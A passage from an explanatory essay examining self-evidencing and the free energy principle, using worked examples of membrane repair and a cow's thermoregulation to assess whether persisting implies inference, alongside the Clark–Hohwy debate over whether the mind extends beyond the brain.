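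This accounts for metamorphosis but leaves the notebook case less certain. Genes and a continuous chain of living stages connect the caterpillar to the butterfly. Learning connects a person to a notebook, but it also connects them to other people, roads and shops, and we wouldn't want to count everything they have learned to use as part of them. Clark appeals to our explanatory interests, which may give us a reason to draw a boundary in a certain place but don't establish whether the system itself maintains it.

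### Regulating the boundary itself

To find out whether a system maintains its boundary, we can treat the boundary as the outcome of regulation. Suppose damage removes 16 per cent of a cell's membrane per hour. Enzymes inside the cell repair the holes, but they also escape through them. If h is the fraction of the membrane that is missing, and the concentration of enzymes is 1 − h, then

dh/dt = 0.16 − h(1 − h).

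The second term is the rate of repair, which depends on both the number of holes and the enzymes left to fill them. The membrane settles with a fifth of it missing. If an accident removes more, the membrane recovers as long as h stays below 0.8. Above that, so many enzymes have escaped that repair can't keep up, and the membrane disappears. If damage exceeds 25 per cent per hour, the membrane disappears whatever state it starts in, because the repair rate, h(1 − h), is never more than 0.25.

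An engineer repairing the same membrane from outside wouldn't lose any tools through the holes. The equation would be dh/dt = 0.16 − h, and the membrane would return to 16 per cent missing from any starting point. When a system regulates its own boundary, the regulator depends on the boundary it maintains, so there is a point of no return before which the system has to act. Self-producing systems are precarious in this definite sense, and the enzymes don't need to represent the membrane for this to be true.

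Such regulation has to preserve an organism's control over what crosses its boundary. It can't simply close every gap, since a cell that let nothing in would starve, and Alex and Bailey open their membranes to each other. In Critch's terms, the organism's decision rule must continue to describe it, including when it opens or replaces its boundary. The rule takes the viscera as an input, so a single rule could in principle cover both the caterpillar and the butterfly, with the state of the insect's genes and hormones determining when it changes.

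This also makes more specific Virgo and colleagues' suggestion that an organism's good set could be its viability region, which would contain the states in which the system still has a boundary and still makes decisions that preserve it. But several divisions of the same world into viscera, boundary and environment may pass this test. A cow maintains her skin, and each bacterium in her gut maintains its own membrane. An antibiotic that saves the cow counts as successful regulation for her but as a fatal disturbance for the bacteria.

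## What is self-evidencing, and does it follow from persisting?

When a cow heals a cut or warms her blood, she also produces evidence that a living cow is still there. The fifth step of the argument treats producing such evidence as central to being an agent. An agent is self-evidencing if it acts and perceives so that its sensations support a model in which it continues to exist.

Hempel introduced the term "self-evidencing" in 1965 for a kind of scientific explanation. An explanation is self-evidencing if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The speed at which a galaxy recedes explains the redshift of its light, and the redshift is an essential part of the evidence that the galaxy is receding.

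Hohwy adapts another of Lipton's examples. You look out of the window and see a footprint in the snow. The best explanation is a burglar, and the footprint is also your evidence for the burglar. This is circular but harmless, because you can see the footprint whether or not you believe in the burglar. The circle becomes vicious if someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint. You can't answer them by appealing to the burglar, because your belief in the burglar rests on the footprint. You need independent evidence, such as a broken lock.

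Hohwy applies this to the brain. He assumes a theory on which everything the brain does serves to reduce prediction error, the difference between the input the brain's model predicts and the input the brain gets. Input that the model explains is evidence for the model. He then treats the agent as the model, so the same input is also evidence that the agent exists. Hempel's idea doesn't include this last step, since the footprint is evidence for a burglar and not for the person looking at it.

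### An animal that expects to be warm

Suppose a cow expects a body temperature of 38.5 °C and her nerves signal 36.5 °C. She can reduce the two-degree error by changing her estimate of her temperature, which is perception, or by making heat until the signal changes, which is action. On Hohwy's account, her brain predicts how her body will feel as it moves, and her reflexes make the prediction come true, without the brain calculating commands for her muscles.

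How much she does of each depends on how far she trusts the report from her nerves. If her expectation and the report are equally reliable, her best estimate is halfway between them, at 37.5. If her expectation has a quarter of the variance of the report, her estimate is 38.1, which leaves 1.6 of the two degrees for action to remove. To act, she must keep an expectation that is currently false. Hohwy admits that this may sound odd, but says that someone who intends to visit a museum predicts the sensations of being there, and gives those sensations a higher probability than the ones they are having now.

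When the cow warms her blood, she makes her model true, because the model is about herself. Someone who stamped a footprint in the snow to support his belief in a burglar would be faking the evidence. A drug that made the cow's nerves signal 38.5°C in any weather would remove the prediction error just as well as warming her blood, but she might freeze. The usual answer is that prediction error has to stay low over the long run, and freezing would eventually produce sensations that a cow doesn't expect.

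### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of a sensation s is −log₂ p(s), where p is the agent's generative model, a joint distribution over hidden causes η and the sensations they produce. For example, a cow's model might give these probabilities to being sheltered or exposed and to having warm or cold skin:

| | Warm skin | Cold skin |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Exposed | 0.05 | 0.15 |

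Warm skin has a probability of 0.75, so its surprise is 0.42 bits. Cold skin has a probability of 0.25 and a surprise of 2 bits.

To calculate surprise, we have to add up the probabilities of every cause that could have produced the sensation. There are two causes here, but thirty causes that can each be present or absent would make more than a billion combinations. As Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, explain, an animal would need exhaustive knowledge of the world outside to evaluate surprise directly. Free energy is a substitute that depends only on the animal's sensory and internal states:

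F = KL[q(η) || p(η | s)] − log₂ p(s)

Here q(η) is the animal's current belief about the causes, and p(η | s) is the belief it should have according to its model. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(η) log₂(q(η)/p(η | s)), which measures how far apart the two beliefs are. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise. We can also write F as the average of −log₂ p(η, s) under q, minus the entropy of q. This form doesn't require p(s), and it is easier to calculate if q is simple.

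Suppose the cow believes with probability 0.8 that she is sheltered, and then her skin turns cold.

| Event | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her skin turns cold and her belief is still 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| She lowers her belief to 0.4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| She walks behind a wall and her skin warms | 1.41 | 0.42 | 1.83 |
| She raises her belief to 0.93 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

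Perception reduces the first term but can't change the second, because her skin is cold whatever she believes. Action reduces the second term by changing the sensation. Here it also makes her belief outdated, which raises the first term until she perceives that she is sheltered.

Statisticians call p(s) the evidence for a model. Suppose an observer is unsure whether a shape in a dark field is this cow, whose surface is warm three quarters of the time, or an object whose surface is warm half the time. Each warm reading multiplies the odds in favour of the cow by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, so ten in a row multiply them by about 58. Each cold reading halves the odds. By keeping warm, the cow therefore raises the evidence for a model of herself, which is what "self-evidencing" means.

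### From persisting to believing

The free energy principle goes further, because it tries to derive such beliefs from the fact that a system persists. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, give a version with explicit conditions. Together with the usual starting point, the argument has six steps:

1. A system that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states. To turn this into mathematics, we assume a steady state, p(x).
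2. If the range is narrow, p(x) has low entropy. Entropy is average surprise, so the system's sensations have low surprise on average, as measured by p itself.
3. We assume that at steady state a Markov blanket, b, separates the internal states μ from the external states η.
4. Each blanket state b has an average external state, η(b), and an average internal state, μ(b). We assume that a function σ, the synchronisation map, takes one to the other, so that σ(μ(b)) = η(b).
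5. We interpret each internal state μ as a belief about the outside, centred on σ(μ). Da Costa and colleagues assume that p is Gaussian, and they give the belief the same spread as the true distribution of η given b.
6. When the internal state is at its average for b, this belief equals p(η | b). The divergence is then zero, and no other internal state would give a lower free energy. The same is true of the average active state, given the sensory state.

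The second step shows only that average surprise is low, not that it is as low as possible. The cow in the example has warm skin three quarters of the time, which gives an average surprise of 0.81 bits. She could lower it to 0.42 bits by always having warm skin, but then she would no longer have the steady state that defined her surprise.

The synchronisation map in step four exists only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. Suppose a cow's skin detects both cold and damp, but her brain responds only to cold. Cold, dry skin and cold, wet skin then correspond to the same average brain state but different average weather, so no function can map the average brain state to the average weather. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the relevant links are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables,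 a map exists with probability one. This mild condition doesn't require anything like a brain.

So self-evidencing in this sense doesn't follow from persisting alone. It also needs a Markov blanket (whose existence is disputed), a map from internal states to external states, and a decision to interpret that map as belief.

### What the averages leave out

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai criticized an earlier version of the argument, in which Friston rewrote the equations of motion so that internal and active states appeared to move down a slope of free energy at each moment. They showed that this rewriting isn't generally correct without further assumptions that Friston hadn't stated, and they gave counterexamples to the original result.

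They also proved that when the result does hold, the attributed belief always equals the true distribution of external states. The divergence is then always zero, so there is never an error for perception to correct. They concluded that the Bayesian interpretation wasn't sufficiently justified, though they didn't claim to rule out the general idea.

Da Costa and colleagues' version avoids this problem by making its claim about average internal states. The actual internal state can differ from the average, and its belief is then wrong. This claim is more careful, but an individual system's beliefs may still not be very good.

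The symmetric nutrient example illustrates this. The membrane concentration b is a blanket, and for a given b the average concentrations outside and inside are both b/2, so the synchronisation map is σ(μ) = μ. If the inside is one unit above its usual level, we attribute to the cell the belief that the outside is also about one unit above its usual level.

| Way of estimating the concentration outside | Average squared error |
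|---|---|
| the belief attributed to the cell | 2 |
| always guessing the usual concentration | 1.5 |
| using the concentration in the membrane | 1 |

The cell's beliefs are therefore worse than no information, because its internal concentration is itself noisy. If the inside had many molecules whose noise averaged out, and the blanket still held, the error could approach 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it concerns the inside's average behavior for each state of the membrane.

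In Da Costa and colleagues' simulations, free energy fell on average after a system received an improbable sensation, and the system's predictions became accurate once it had settled. They explain that this happens simply because probable states have low free energy. A system returning to its usual states will show this pattern whether or not it has a mechanism for predicting them.

### Is it true by definition?

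*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2020) describes the generative model as just an interpretation of the steady state. The obvious objection is that p(s) then only measures how often the system has each sensation, so saying that a cow avoids surprise would mean only that she usually has the sensations she usually has.

Suppose a second cow is too ill to keep warm, and her skin is cold three quarters of the time. Her average surprise is 0.81 bits under her own distribution, the same as the healthy cow's, but 1.60 bits under the healthy cow's distribution. The claim that survival requires low surprise is informative only if the distribution comes from somewhere other than the behaviour we want to explain.

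Corcoran and colleagues take the standard from the phenotype, the states typical of that kind of organism. Dry land is very surprising for a fish but not for a land animal. This makes the claim more than a tautology, because an individual can fail to meet the standard. But this approach is close to Ashby's assumption that an animal's species fixes its essential variables, and it has the same difficulty with tadpoles and frogs.

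Another reply is that a general principle, such as Ashby's law of requisite variety, can be true by definition and still be useful. That is fair, but the explanation then comes from the particular model of an animal, with its senses and possible actions, and we have to test that model separately.

A rock seems to be self-evidencing too. It stays within a narrow range of states, and its internal temperature depends on its surface temperature, which depends on the air. If the surface is a Markov blanket, we can interpret a warm interior as a belief that the air is warm. Friston accepts most of this, since *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* attempts a theory of every "thing". He treats autonomous things, whose internal states matter for their behaviour, as a special case.

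Da Costa and colleagues suggest that cognitive systems may differ from simpler ones in how much structure their generative models have. Hohwy likewise thinks that a human brain and a rudimentary system that barely models its surroundings are self-evidencing in the same sense. The theory is so broad that the rock isn't a counterexample, but this also means we learn very little about what something can do by calling it self-evidencing.

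### The dark room

One objection is that animals can't be minimising surprise. If they were, it seems they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Instead, they explore, play and look for food.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the animal's model, not on how varied its sensations are. Suppose a cow's daytime model gives a probability of 0.24 to each of four sights (grass, trees, sky and other cows) and 0.04 to complete darkness. Each ordinary sight then carries about 2.1 bits of surprise, and darkness carries about 4.6 bits every time she looks. She would also become hungry in a dark room, which is improbable under her model. Animals that live in caves have different models and stay in the dark.

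This answers the objection if the model is fixed. If the cow can learn, she might reduce her surprise by coming to expect darkness, and eventually hunger. Corcoran and colleagues ask why an agent should preserve its model instead of letting it change with the environment, and say that the free energy principle allows both. So learning must leave some expectations unchanged. Natural selection could explain why, since cows that learned to expect starvation would have few calves, but that explanation relies on what cows need to survive rather than on surprise.

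The reply also makes the theory hard to refute. If a cow stays in the barn, we can say that she expects the barn, and if she leaves, we can say that she expects grass. Even the space probe that burns up in a planet's atmosphere could count as minimising surprise if its model gives a high probability to sending back readings. To test the theory, we would have to find out what an animal expects in one situation and use that to predict what it does in another.

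### Acting as if it infers

Even if the mathematics describes a system correctly, it doesn't follow that the system performs any inference. Corcoran and colleagues say this and leave open whether the principle is a useful way of describing behaviour or a claim about what organisms really are. Da Costa and colleagues write that internal states "look as if" they infer external ones.

Clark gives the example of a single-celled organism that responds directly to chemicals in the water. It may survive very well without generating any prediction to compare with its input. Saying that it predicts its sensations is then either false or shorthand for saying that its structure suits its surroundings. Hohwy's theory of the brain is more specific: higher levels of the cortex send predictions to lower levels, which send back only the errors. That theory could be false even if every organism had a blanket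 and a synchronisation map.

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, defend a position between these. They treat representations as useful fictions, but argue that the principle still lets us assign definite content to an organism's internal states. They also discuss a difficult case. Skin darkens with exposure to the sun, yet we wouldn't ordinarily say it represents the sun. A synchronisation map could apparently assign beliefs to a suntan too, so we need some other reason to say a brain has beliefs and a suntan doesn't.

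Da Costa and colleagues propose recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them, then testing for a blanket and a synchronisation map. These tests would show whether the description fits. To show that a brain uses its predictions, experimenters would also have to change those predictions and see whether behaviour changed as the theory implies.

### When does a model become cognitive?

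Corcoran and colleagues offer a way to separate minds from other self-evidencing systems. They start from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with a complex environment. On a generous reading, this makes bacteria cognitive, because they adjust their behaviour when conditions change. Corcoran and colleagues think this flexibility isn't enough, and that cognition begins when an agent can detach itself from the present and consider situations that don't exist.

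For example, one cow might shiver when her blood cools. Another might make extra heat at dusk, before the air gets cold. This kind of regulation by prediction is called allostasis. A third might stand in warm sunshine and compare how cold she would be tonight behind the hedge and in the barn. All three keep themselves warm, but only the third has to represent a possibility that she may never experience.

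"Counterfactual" seems to have a wider meaning here than it did for Nayebi, who used it for what would have happened on a particular past occasion. The third cow only needs to predict the results of actions she could take. That requires much the same causal knowledge as an agent needs to choose between actions.

The proposal fits our ordinary idea of thinking. It also explains why such models would be worth having, since an agent that can compare possible futures can prepare for kinds of uncertainty that a fixed response can't handle. But this ability doesn't follow from the derivation above. The synchronisation map links the inside of a system to its present surroundings, given the current state of its blanket. If the cow always chooses the barn, her steady state contains no record of a night behind the hedge. Persisting might make her a model in the weak sense, but it isn't enough for her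 to know what she has avoided.

### Is the mind shut off from the world?

Hohwy also concludes from the example of the hoaxers that the mind is secluded behind an "evidentiary boundary" and can know what lies beyond it only by inference. If you doubt the footprint, you can look for a broken lock, but no independent evidence remains if you doubt all your sensory input at once. You couldn't rule out that a scientist was deceiving you by producing exactly the sensations you are having now.

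In his view, the mind still receives feedback from the world in the form of prediction errors, and it couldn't perceive anything without them. But his boundary encloses only the brain and the sense organs, so the rest of the body is outside the mind, along with phones, notebooks and other people.

The sceptical part of this argument is right that evidence can't change the odds between two hypotheses if both give the same probability to every sensation, whatever the agent does. But someone who starts out thinking there is a one in a million chance that a scientist is deceiving them will still think so after a lifetime of experience, so inference alone gives them no reason to become more doubtful. This applies to anyone who learns from evidence, whether or not their skull or their senses form a Markov blanket.

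Clark accepts that a brain in a vat couldn't discover its situation, but in *Busting out* he denies that having a predictive brain means the mind is confined to the skull. He argues that predictive brains can take part in larger circuits of thought that include the body and its surroundings. Even a person in a simulated world could use simulated fingers to count and leave themselves simulated notes.

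For Hohwy, a notebook is only something the brain has beliefs about. When a man with memory problems uses one to find a museum, he trusts its information more than most of what he sees and favours plans that involve consulting it. Hohwy thinks this explains the notebook's special role. He adds that the notebook doesn't exchange predictions and errors with the brain, as a part of the brain would.

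Clark replies with imaginary aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images. The images do nothing until the alien retrieves one and interprets it, much as it would interpret something it saw. We would still count them as part of the alien's mind, so a part of a mind needn't make predictions itself. He compares such memories to stones that some birds swallow, which are inert but help the birds digest their food.

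The example answers Hohwy's point about exchanging predictions, although it doesn't establish that a notebook is part of anyone's mind. Hohwy also argues that the system that keeps prediction error low over the long run is probably the ordinary biological organism. This is a reason to exclude the notebook, but it is hard to reconcile with excluding most of the body, since a brain alone wouldn't survive long. As Clark points out, asking whether something is inside the mind's blanket only restates the question of whether it is part of the mind.

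Clark also discusses a later observation by Hohwy, who now imagines the deceiver as a demon. When the victim tries to raise an arm, the demon has to supply the sensations of a rising arm, or the victim's prediction errors would grow. The victim therefore controls part of what the demon does, and could be wrong about what the world is made of and still regulate what they feel.

### What self-evidencing adds to regulation

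For Conant and Ashby, the good set is separate from the regulator's response, and in Wentworth's theorem the utility function is separate from the stored model. Self-evidencing uses the same distribution to specify what the agent predicts and what it tries to bring about, so a single quantity, free energy, covers both perception and action. The model is also specifically of a world in which this agent survives.

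If one probability distribution represents both what an agent predicts and what it seeks, it will be wrong about at least one of them whenever the two differ. A cow, for example, might correctly predict a 60 per cent chance of being cold tomorrow and still be built to keep herself warm. A modeller can use separate distributions, but that gives up much of the simplicity that made the theory attractive.

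The theory's account of action is also very close to ordinary regulation. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the average active and internal states minimise a weighted squared distance from a set-point, with weights that come from the steady state. They describe this as a simple form of homeostasis. With further assumptions, they obtain something like the method used in most industrial controllers, which respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

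The mathematics works equally well for any set-point, so the standard of success in the claim that an agent seeks evidence for its own life has to come from the viability region. Knowledge of causes must also come from elsewhere, because the temperature in the house with the exact thermostat is never surprising, yet it doesn't reveal the heater's effect.
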